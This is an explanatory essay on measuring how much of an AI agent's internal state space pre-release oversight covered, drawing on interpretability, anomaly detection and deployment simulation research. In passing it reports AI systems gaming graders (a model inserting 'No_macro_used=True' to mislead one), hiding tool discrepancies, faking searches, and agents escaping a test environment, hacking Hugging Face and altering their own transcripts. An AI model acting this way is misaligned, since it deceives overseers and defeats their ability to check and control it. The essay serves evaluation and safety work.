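# How much of an AI model's internal state space human oversight has covered

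## The question and the background it needs

Before a company releases an AI model, people and automatic graders examine how it behaves in a limited set of situations. Oversight coverage measures how much of the model's range of internal states this examination covered. It compares the numbers the model computes leading up to an important action in real use with the numbers it computed during the examination.

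In this fictional example, a company has an agent, which is a language model that can act through software tools as well as write. The agent keeps a firm's accounts and can send payments and delete records. Before release, the company runs it through 20,000 test episodes, each a whole task from the first instruction to the last action. An automatic grader marks every episode, and a person reads 600 of them. The tests go well. The company then deploys the agent and logs 5,000 high-stakes actions, which are payments and deletions whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse. When the agent sends a payment in its third week of real work, is its internal state of a kind that the evaluators examined, or of a kind that never came up in testing?

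Tests alone cannot answer this question. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that current practice assumes a model's performance on test data puts an upper bound on its risk in use. Its example is a language model that is tested on prompts with almost no toxic language, then released to the public, where some users write almost nothing but toxic language. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes most pre-release evaluations as too narrow, unrepresentative and recognisable as tests. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tracks it by comparing how often a model remarks on being in a test during evaluations and during deployment.

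Measuring coverage would require less than a full understanding of the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it. Measuring coverage would not close that gap, because an evaluator could establish that a model's payment came from a familiar kind of internal state without knowing what that state means.

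### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and appends it to the sequence, and the cycle repeats. An agent acts by producing tool calls, which are runs of tokens in a fixed format, such as the name of a payment function followed by a payee and an amount. The software around the model recognises the format and carries out the call.

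Most current language models are transformers. In the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give of them, the model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes up through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the case of GPT-3. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. If x₀ is a token's starting vector and fₖ is what layer k contributes, then after layer n the stream holds

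xₙ = x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

The layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing itself. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information from one token's stream to another's, so the vector at the end of a long document can carry information from the first page.

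An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the network computes. An internal state here means the residual stream at one chosen layer and one chosen token, which is a single vector of typically several thousand numbers. Activation space is the space of all possible vectors of this kind, so each state is one point in it. The individual coordinates have no built-in meaning. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the layers' weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Saying in what respect two states are alike therefore requires a further method for interpreting the raw numbers.

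There are also far too many internal states for people to examine each one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes agents that run for dozens or hundreds of steps, and long tasks whose records exceed 100,000 tokens. Counting one state per layer for each token, a model with 96 layers produces 9.6 million states in an episode of 100,000 tokens, and 192 billion in 20,000 such episodes. Most of these states occur at uninteresting tokens, such as a comma in a file listing.

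So the evaluator has to pick a layer and a position. The last token before the tool call is a sensible candidate for the position. By then the model has processed all the context it will have when it starts writing the call. This choice also gives one state per action, so the company's 5,000 logged actions become 5,000 points. The layer is harder to choose. In early layers the vector still mostly reflects the current token, and in late layers it increasingly reflects the token the model will write next. Researchers often try several layers, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) does.

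Any such choice misses some information, because attention can reach back to every earlier token while the model writes the rest of the call, so information can affect the amount or the payee without passing through the chosen state. Failures to act cause a different problem. If an agent should have reversed a duplicate payment and didn't, there is no tool call to measure from. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026), which studied simple classifiers that read an agent's internal states for signs of error, had a similar problem in 311 cases of a missing tool call. The records had no valid token boundaries for the call, so the study could not calculate the detection scores that depend on those tokens.

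Newer designs make the internal state even harder to define and measure. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) have several parallel residual stream vectors per token instead of one, and each layer mixes them into a single vector before working on it. The internal state could then mean all the parallel vectors or only the mixture. These models also accept contexts of a million tokens, ten times the length assumed above.

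### Coverage in ordinary software

Software engineers have long had ways to measure how much of a program their tests exercised. A coverage criterion is a rule that fixes which items a set of tests should exercise and what share of them it did exercise. A five-line program is enough to show how criteria differ:

```
def pay(known, approved):
    status = "held"
    if known or approved:
        status = "sent"
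    return status
```

Suppose the firm's rule is that a payment goes out only if the payee is known and a manager has approved it, but the programmer has typed "or" instead of "and".

Statement coverage is the share of lines that the tests execute. One test, with a known payee and an approval, runs all five lines and correctly returns "sent", so statement coverage is 100% even though the bug is still there. Branch coverage, which aviation engineers call decision coverage, also requires the check on the third line to come out both true and false. A second test, with an unknown payee and no approval, correctly returns "held" and brings branch coverage to 100%, but neither test reveals the bug.

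Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This program needs three tests: one with only a known payee, one with only an approval, and one with neither. In the first test, the program returns "sent" instead of the "held" required by the rule, which exposes the bug. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that means at least 11 tests rather than 1,024.

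*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how aviation uses these criteria. The guidance for airborne software assigns each program a level based on a safety assessment. Level C requires statement coverage, level B adds decision coverage, and level A, for the most critical software, adds MC/DC. Stricter criteria apply where failure would do more harm, and the same reasoning supports counting an agent's payments and deletions but not its routine file reads.

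The tutorial describes coverage as "a measure, not a method or a test". Engineers write tests from the requirements, then use coverage analysis to find code that the tests never ran, including code that serves no stated requirement. A line counts as exercised only if it has run and someone has compared its behaviour with the requirements. Likewise, an agent's internal state should count as covered only if someone examined the episode in which it arose, because an unexamined episode provides no evidence.

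In an AI agent, ordinary branch coverage applies to the software around the model, usually called the harness, which has branches like any other program. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) measured coverage of the branches that depend on a model's output and found it uneven, with the worst coverage where the relevant inputs were hard to list in advance. The model itself is a long series of multiplications and additions. It runs the same code on nearly every input, and only the numbers change, so a single test gives close to full statement coverage. That makes statement coverage almost useless as a measure of how thoroughly the model has been tested. Models that route each token to a few of many sub-networks are a partial exception.

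From 2017 onwards, researchers therefore redefined coverage in terms of those numbers. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on this approach. The best-known early form of this approach, neuron coverage, counts the neurons that a set of tests switches on. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) tests neuron coverage criteria on transformers.

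Work on agents has mostly counted external things instead. *AgentAssay* (2026) combines five kinds of coverage, including the share of tools tested, in a geometric mean, so a zero on any one makes the whole figure zero. *Skill Coverage* (2026) measures the share of behaviours belonging to an agent's skills (packaged instructions for particular kinds of task) that came up in test runs. Average coverage for the agents it measured was between 39% and 46%. An agent's success rate was a poor guide to its coverage. The agent with the lowest success rate, 33%, had 43.7% coverage, while one that succeeded 53% of the time had 43.6%. Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted measure of adequacy for agent testing.

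### The measure

The measure that answers the accounts company's question is

oversight coverage = Pr(s in R)

Here, s is an internal state drawn at random from the states behind high-stakes actions in deployment. An inspected state is one that arose in an episode an overseer examined to some stated standard. R, the inspected region, is the part of activation space close enough to inspected states for the evidence about them to apply. The simplest way to estimate oversight coverage is to count the logged states that fall inside R. If 4,000 of the company's 5,000 logged states did, its coverage would be about 80%, and the other 1,000 actions would have come from states to which the evidence from testing does not apply.

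Oversight coverage, Pr(s in R), is a share of occurrences, so it weights each kind of state by how often it arises. A code coverage report gives a line that runs once a year the same weight as one that runs every second. Oversight coverage is closer to what ecologists call sample coverage, the proportion of individuals in a population that belong to species already in the sample. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' methods to software. A survey can miss most of a forest's species and still have high sample coverage if the missing ones are rare. In the same way, the company could have 99% oversight coverage after testing only a small fraction of the kinds of state its agent can enter. The remaining 1% would be 50 payments and deletions, which might well be the unusual ones.

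A probability also needs a stated distribution. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) defines a deployment as the model together with its prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, and notes that changing any of these may change the runs. If a company gives its agent a new payment tool in March, the coverage figure from February no longer describes the current deployment.

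Coverage can't be calculated until someone defines R, which first requires deciding what counts as inspected. The company could build R from all 20,000 graded episodes or only from the 600 (3%) that a person read. If R consists of every point within a fixed distance of an inspected state, switching to the stricter standard can't enlarge R, so the coverage figure can only fall or stay the same. Readers can therefore learn very little from a reported coverage of 80% unless the company also states which standard it used.

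A measure of coverage also needs a rule for when a new state is close enough to an inspected one to count as covered. One approach divides activation space into countable units such as features, which are directions or patterns that represent something recognisable, like a topic or an intention. The other uses distance from the inspected states, or how densely they lie around a point. Böhme relates an old objection to software testing, from the computer scientist John Rushby, that also applies to the second approach. A bridge behaves continuously, so engineers can test it at a few critical points and infer the rest, but software can behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs, so testers learn only about the cases they run. Böhme replies that statistics now has estimators that don't assume continuity. But those estimators count discrete kinds of behaviour, so the reply supports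 the approach by units more than the approach by distance. Neural networks are smoother than ordinary programs, which weakens Rushby's objection somewhat, but it still applies because a small shift in an internal state can change whether a model sends a payment or holds it.

Even with R fixed, the company has to estimate the share from a sample of 5,000 logged states, which are not independent. For example, an agent that sends forty payments in one episode contributes forty states that are probably very similar.

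### What researchers have published

The parts of this measure have been published, but as of December 2026, no published work appears to compute the whole measure for a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

*RACC* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. It finds a language model's internal representations of safety-related concepts, then scores a set of safety tests by which concepts, and which combinations of them, the tests activate. The score applies only to the test set and does not account for the states the model enters in deployment.

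Two other works supply possible units. Both use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite an internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) gives a formula for how strongly a suite of benchmarks exercises each feature and labels some features as missing from the suite. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) treats the set of features that a benchmark activates as a fingerprint of what the benchmark tests.

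Research on mechanistic anomaly detection uses something very like an inspected region. The detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* learn the distribution of activations on a trusted set of examples and flag cases that differ from it, in one setting to catch odd behaviour the first time it arises in deployment. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) examines whether an output came from the same mechanisms as the trusted examples. Both papers take the trusted set as given, whereas an account of oversight would have to justify that trust by recording who examined which episodes and how closely.

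Unlike the others, Williams and colleagues have a sample of real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of OpenAI models, regenerating responses with a candidate model and comparing the predicted rate of each kind of misbehaviour with the rate after release. They argue that, with their method, coverage depends largely on simulating enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find what is wrong in them. But they compare tests with deployment using only the text the model produced, not its internal states. Measuring how well oversight covered the internal states that occur in real use would require stored states from real traffic and a record of what each overseer examined before release. For a closed model, only the developer is likely to have both.

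## The argument for measuring coverage inside the model instead of over its inputs

The accounts company already has the text of its 20,000 test episodes and of every real episode that ended in a payment or a deletion. It could compare the two sets of text without ever looking inside the model. Comparing internal states takes more storage and computing, and it requires access to the model's weights, which the company may not have. The case for going to that trouble is a short argument:

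1. Evidence from a test carries over only to situations like the tested one.
2. The likeness that matters is likeness in how the model processes the situations.
3. Internal states record that processing.
4. So evaluators should measure coverage over internal states.

### Two pairs of prompts

A March 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, contains two pairs of concrete cases for testing the premises. The researchers broke the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features and drew attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the features drove one another and finally the output.

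The Michael prompts differ only in the surname. One asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, and the other asks the same about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. The model answers "Basketball" for Jordan and apologises for not knowing about Batkin. According to the graphs, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for well-known people suppress it for Jordan but not for Batkin. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

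The same feature is active in two addition prompts that look nothing alike. One is "calc: 36+59=", and the other is a passage of scientific citations that breaks off where the model has to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it helps produce an answer ending in 5. The first answer is 95. The second is 1995, because the model in effect adds the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. Swapping that feature for the one that handles 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

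### Trying the premises

If a model correctly answers a tester's questions about a hundred famous athletes, that is good evidence about how it handles other famous athletes, but very little evidence about what it does with an unknown name, even though the prompts differ by one word. With the addition prompts, evidence can apply to prompts that are worded very differently. A tester who found a fault in the 6-plus-9 feature using plain sums should expect wrong years in citations too. Correct sums are weaker evidence about citations, because they test only the addition step, and the model also has to recognise the journal and recall when it started.

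So the premise that evidence carries over only to similar situations fits both pairs, but random sampling is a large exception. If the company drew its test episodes at random from the traffic the agent would later meet, it could put a limit on the failure rate without asking whether any two episodes resemble each other. With no failures in n independent draws, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which for 20,000 episodes is 0.015%. But most test suites are not random samples of real use, and the limit is an average over all actions, so it can't be used to identify which payment in the third week is the strange one. The premise still holds for tests that people wrote or selected, and for judgements about particular actions.

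*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal account of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an early statement of the second premise, that likeness in processing is what matters. (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge, or finding out what a model knows when its output may not show it.) Its example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In all the ordinary examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a robber swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames, the model predicts the same footage, but its calculation now includes a robber and a replica. ARC proposes to flag such cases by checking whether the explanation that fits the ordinary examples still fits the new one. This differs from looking for odd inputs, because a model can process an innocuous input oddly or an odd input normally. ARC concedes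 that it does not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", so the premise lacks a precise test.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes language models that its team fine-tuned on questions and answers to create a simple version of the problem. The models learned to answer as accurately as they could when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when the same question began with "Bob:". A text comparison would rate the two prompts as nearly identical, unless someone already knew to look for Bob. Mallen and Belrose (2023), who introduced these models, used the models' internals to flag untruthful answers with an AUROC of 94%. Given one untruthful and one truthful answer, their detector rated the untruthful one as more anomalous 94% of the time. The result shows that internal differences can be easy to detect when training deliberately put them there. However,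 a later study of such models, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, concluded that the methods may suit low-stakes uses but probably need to improve before anyone relies on them where the stakes are high.

Similar processing is a reason to expect similar behaviour from the model, but whether that behaviour is right can depend on facts the model never receives. In payments, for example, a fraudster might copy a supplier's invoice perfectly and change only the account number. The agent may process the forgery exactly as it processes a genuine invoice and pay the fraudster, and its internal state would look familiar.

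The third premise, that internal states record the processing, is the weakest. A state is an intermediate result and can contain a lot that the rest of the calculation ignores. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post by researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this point with the example of a layer that uses ten neurons to approximate x², where the rest of the network uses only one combination of the ten. The neurons take different values for inputs of 3 and −3, but that combination comes to about 9 both times. A distance computed over all ten neurons would count these as different cases, although the model processes them identically from then on. The post proposes using information about what later layers do with the activations. The addition prompts raise the same worry. They share an important step, but the state for the citation presumably also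 holds information about journals and polymer chemistry, so the two whole vectors could lie far apart.

It also matters which token the state is taken from. The Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Altering them changed the final rhyme only when the researchers did so at that token. An agent might likewise settle on a payment hundreds of tokens before the tool call. The state just before the call would then contain the decision but perhaps little about how the model reached it.

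Whether two prompts count as alike can depend on the layer. The same study translated paragraphs into French and Chinese and measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and much lower near the beginning and the end. A French episode could therefore count as covered by English tests at layer 40 but uncovered at layer 5. With three translations of a prompt asking for the opposite of "small", 20 of 27 features that the researchers had labelled multilingual were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three attribution graphs.

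### Different prompts, different states

A more basic objection to the conclusion is that measuring coverage over internal states might only be a roundabout way of measuring coverage over prompts, because an internal state is a fixed function of the text that came before it. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the objection. It proves that, under stated conditions, this function is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts give different internal states.

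Write F(p) for the internal state after prompt p, where p includes every token so far, even those the model wrote itself. Then, with probability one,

F(p) ≠ F(q) whenever p ≠ q

The theorem applies to transformers that process text from left to right, with at least one attention head in every layer, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Every component must be real-analytic, which means smooth enough that a power series describes it near each point. The starting weights must come from a continuous probability distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

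The proof takes two fixed prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights. This function is zero when the prompts collide, meaning they have the same state. Because the function is real-analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, so the function isn't zero everywhere, and random starting weights have no chance of producing a collision. Training doesn't create collisions either, because a training step can't squash a region of weights that has volume into one that has none. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result extends from one pair to all pairs up to that length.

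This proof concerns the final layer. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the analysis to each layer separately, which an evaluator needs when working with a middle layer. Both results assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Neither rules out collisions that someone forces by giving two tokens the same starting vector, and von Strauss's proof doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, both of which are common.

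Nikolaou and colleagues tested real models by taking 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code and comparing the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They found no collisions in any of the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions. They estimated that this search covered more than 343 billion pairs per model. Rounding the weights to four bits produced no collisions either. Von Strauss rounded the activations instead and found no collisions at eight bits but a small number at four bits, mostly in the deepest layers. These tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, since a vocabulary of 128,000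 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens.

Exact internal states are therefore as numerous as prompts. If the company counted a deployed state as covered only when it exactly matched an inspected one, it would need a test episode with identical text up to the payment. Because the record contains dates and invoice numbers, that would almost never happen, and coverage would be close to zero.

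What activation space offers instead is a different way to measure how close two prompts are. The distance between prompts p and q becomes

d(p, q) = ‖F(p) − F(q)‖

or some other comparison of the two states. Any region R of activation space corresponds to a set of prompts, namely those that F sends into R, so the objection is right that internal coverage is coverage of prompts. But almost nobody could draw the boundary of that set by reading the prompts. The argument for looking inside survives if distances between states track likeness in processing better than distances between texts do. Injectivity can't settle that, since it guarantees only that the distance between different prompts isn't zero. The comparison has to put Jordan far from Batkin and the sum near the citation, at least for the step they share.

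Von Strauss compared prompts of equal length, dividing the distance between their internal states by the number of token positions at which the prompts differed. Among the pairs where the state moved least per changed token, this ratio fell as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, especially in the larger models. An agent's record can be two hundred times longer than 512 tokens. If the trend continues to that length, which nobody seems to have checked, changing one account number in the record might barely move the state. Von Strauss also found that distances grow with depth largely because the vectors get longer, so the same radius isn't comparable across layers.

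Injectivity also creates a privacy risk, because if states determine the text, someone may be able to recover customers' data from stored states. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small's states without error, and Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search to recover 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. Both methods need the state at every token, and the company would keep only one state per payment. Nobody has yet published an efficient way to recover a prompt from its final state alone, but the theorem implies that the information is there, so the company still couldn't treat its stored states as anonymous when sharing them with an outside auditor.

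### Sampling real conversations

Several methods measure coverage from outside the model. The best developed is the deployment simulation of Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, in which an unreleased model writes the next reply in a uniform random sample of conversations from a current model's recent traffic. The method relies on the exception to the first premise because the sample is drawn this way. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the same graders count the known kinds before and after release.

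Coverage then becomes largely a matter of sample size and auditing, as Williams and colleagues argue. If a kind of situation makes up a share p of traffic, then n random conversations miss it completely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A million conversations will almost certainly include something that happens once in 100,000, but they have about a 90% chance of missing something that happens once in 10 million. Random sampling doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which situations belong in the test, or to have a theory of what makes situations alike.

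Auditing is harder to quantify, because misbehaviour can be in the sample without anyone noticing it. When the researchers checked GPT-5.4's real traffic for new misbehaviour, they had about 700,000 sampled items and set the detection threshold at roughly 0.003%, a rate that would produce about 20 examples. They assumed that the audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times. The support for this assumption is one retrospective case, in which an audit of simulated traffic would have exposed "calculator hacking" before GPT-5.1's release. In calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

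The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than the baseline, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the baseline in 7 (54%). Over 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the simulation.

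The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

The method would be harder to apply to an accounts agent. The main study left out business accounts, conversations with attachments and traffic from other companies' software, which is where such an agent would work. It also regenerated only one reply per conversation, while an agent takes many steps, each of which depends on what its tools return. No company can let an unreleased model send real payments as a test, so another model has to simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding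 episodes from OpenAI's own staff. When the simulating model had access to the code and to records of earlier tool calls, the simulated episodes fooled a judge model 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them from real ones. That result is encouraging for code, but a payment tool that launches in March has no earlier traffic to replay.

Internal measurement might catch some of what simulation misses. It can score a single payment as the agent makes it, whereas simulation estimates a rate for a whole category. It could flag a rare situation missing from the sample, or a normal-looking reply produced by unusual processing that no grader had a category for. After release, comparing internal states from simulated and real conversations might also have helped with the 21-fold error by showing where the two environments differed.

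Simulation estimates how often the model misbehaves. No coverage figure does this, because a model can make the same mistake in a thousand familiar states. Outsiders can also run a version of simulation, even on a closed model. Using a public set of chats from 2023 and 2024 in place of OpenAI's own traffic, Williams and colleagues got estimates that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using the private data. If I had to choose between simulation and coverage for a chat product with plenty of past traffic, I would pick simulation as the safer choice.

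### Maps of scenarios and lists of harms

Developers of self-driving cars instead describe the situations a car can meet and count how many of them the tests include. A scenario is a short stretch of traffic with stated features, such as another car cutting in at a given speed and distance. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) proposes measures of whether a set of scenarios captures everything relevant in recorded driving data. In an experiment with more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, the scenarios reached 100% coverage of the recorded data under certain conditions. Future research still has to determine whether the recordings themselves are complete.

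The accounts company could draw up a similar map. Suppose it lists six features of a payment, such as the type of payee, the size of the amount and the source of the instruction, with four possible values each. That makes 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, too many to test thoroughly. Covering every pair of values is much easier, because the 15 pairs of features have 16 combinations each, which makes 240 cells, and every test episode fills 15 of them.

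The main advantage of such a map over activation space is that people can read it. An engineer who sees an empty cell for "new payee, instruction by email" knows which test to write, whereas someone has to read the episode to learn what is different about a point far from all inspected states. But the map contains only the features somebody thought of. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the field, observes that methods which group scenarios by their features cover the space only as well as those features describe it. If nobody listed "credit note that reverses an earlier payment", the map can be full without a single test of one. Internal measurement might expose the omission, because the model's states in those cases could cluster far from the tested ones.

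Lists of harms have the same weakness. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a safety benchmark's authors had in mind and the population that uses the system. Automated attackers can search a fixed list of harms faster and more cheaply than people, but they don't find harms missing from the list. Gaikwad compares this with bank security in the early 1990s, when cryptographers checked the mathematics while almost all cash-machine fraud came from mistakes in implementation and human procedure.

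To see whether the gap persists, Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe replies in English, so an evaluator who tested only in English would have found no problem, but it replied unsafely to 35 of the 375 translated requests (9.3%). Another model graded the replies and no native speakers checked the grades, so the rates for individual languages are uncertain, but the overall difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0013).

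An internal measure might not have caught this. Near the input, where features are mostly specific to one language, the Yoruba requests would probably have looked unfamiliar, giving an evaluator a reason to test them. In the middle layers, where translations share more features, the same requests could have fallen close to the English ones and counted as covered, even though the model was more likely to comply with them. A simple map with "language" as one of its features would have shown the gap as five empty rows.

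## What it takes for an internal state to have been inspected

The accounts company has to decide how closely someone must have looked at an episode before its internal state counts as inspected. It could choose any of four standards, from the loosest to the strictest:

1. The agent ran the episode and the company kept the record.
2. An automatic grader scored the result.
3. A person read the transcript, which is the written record of what the agent was told, wrote and did.
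4. Someone examined the internal state itself, with a tool that turns its numbers into something readable.

Suppose each of the 20,000 test episodes contains one payment or deletion, and so counts as one state. The grader scored all 20,000 episodes, and a person read 600. Examining internal states requires specialists, who might finish 40. An episode that ran but was never checked provides no evidence, so the loosest count worth using is the 20,000 episodes the grader scored.

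Coverage falls more slowly than these counts do. Suppose the agent's actions come in distinct kinds, and inspecting one state of a kind covers the whole kind. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of real actions and qᵢ of test episodes, then inspecting n test states chosen at random gives an expected coverage of

Σ pᵢ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ]

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of the n states is of kind i. Suppose that ten common kinds each make up 5% of the test episodes and 500 rare kinds each make up 0.1%. Suppose also that in real use, 20% of actions belong to kinds that are missing from the tests, and the other 80% have the same mix as the tests.

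| Standard | States inspected | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A grader scored the result | 20,000 | 80% |
| A person read the transcript | 600 | 58% |
| A specialist examined the state | 40 | 36% |

Counting only the episodes that were read, rather than all those that were graded, reduces the number of inspected states by 97% but lowers coverage by only 22 percentage points, because 600 random episodes include nearly all the common kinds and about 45% of the rare ones. The company might instead choose odd-looking episodes for close reading. That is a good way to find faults, but it leaves the ordinary payments uninspected, so coverage under the stricter standards could be much lower.

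### Cases that are hard to count

If a reader goes through an episode and doesn't notice that the agent paid the same invoice twice, the state still counts as inspected, because the standard is about what the reader did, not whether the reader was right. This is awkward because later double payments will look familiar and the evidence attached to them will be wrong.

The company can at least plant faulty episodes among the 600 to measure how often its readers miss faults. If readers catch a share d of the planted faults and find no real ones in n randomly chosen episodes, the 95% limit on the fault rate is about 3/(nd) instead of 3/n. With 600 episodes and d = 0.8, the limit is 0.63%, compared with 0.5% for perfect readers. This assumes real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones. When a fault turns up in real use, the company should also reread the inspected episodes closest to it and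 correct any wrong verdicts.

Even a perfect reader of a transcript can inspect only what the transcript contains. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries.

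Transcripts may also be getting less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes the plans of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If an agent decides on a payment without writing down why, someone reading the transcript learns little more than the grader did.

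Graders have particular trouble with good outputs produced for bad reasons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. A grader that checked only the sum would pass this episode. An accounts agent with the same habit might report the balance it expected instead of the one the bank's software returned, and be wrong. The company should therefore record what the grader checked, because inspecting a state for the right amount doesn't amount to inspecting it for honest reporting.

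During reinforcement learning, a model attempts a huge number of tasks, and an automatic grader scores the attempts so that the training process can favour the better ones. If the company counted these training episodes as inspected, they could easily outnumber its 20,000 test episodes. One reason to leave them out is that training keeps changing the weights, so the states belong to earlier versions of the model. The company could run the old transcripts through the finished model to get new states, but the finished model might never have written those transcripts.

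The other reason is that training rewards a model for satisfying this same grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions forbade macros (short commands that expand into longer code), but the model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. Nothing it wrote mentioned a grader, but when the researchers translated its internal states into text, the text described the line as a way to mislead one. A high score on such an episode would be evidence about the grader's weaknesses as much as about the model.

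The last hard case is an episode of thousands of tokens in which someone examined the state at only one. If that token is the one just before the tool call, the company has inspected the state that its coverage figure uses, but it can't claim to have inspected the episode. Sampling more tokens only partly solves this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the internal state at 50 random tokens from each transcript to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was in a test. In one test, the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the internal check found it, apparently because the written remark took up a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. If the passage that reveals the suspicion makes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens miss it completely about 60% of the time. Even states right next to the written remark showed no sign of the suspicion.

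### Translating a state into text

The tool behind several of these examples, the natural language autoencoder, is the most direct way yet of letting a person read an internal state. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes in one internal state, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original vector. If h is the state and ĥ is the rebuilt version, the error is

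‖h − ĥ‖²

and a good description is one that gives a small error. The usual score is the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average error divided by the average squared distance of states from their mean. Always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

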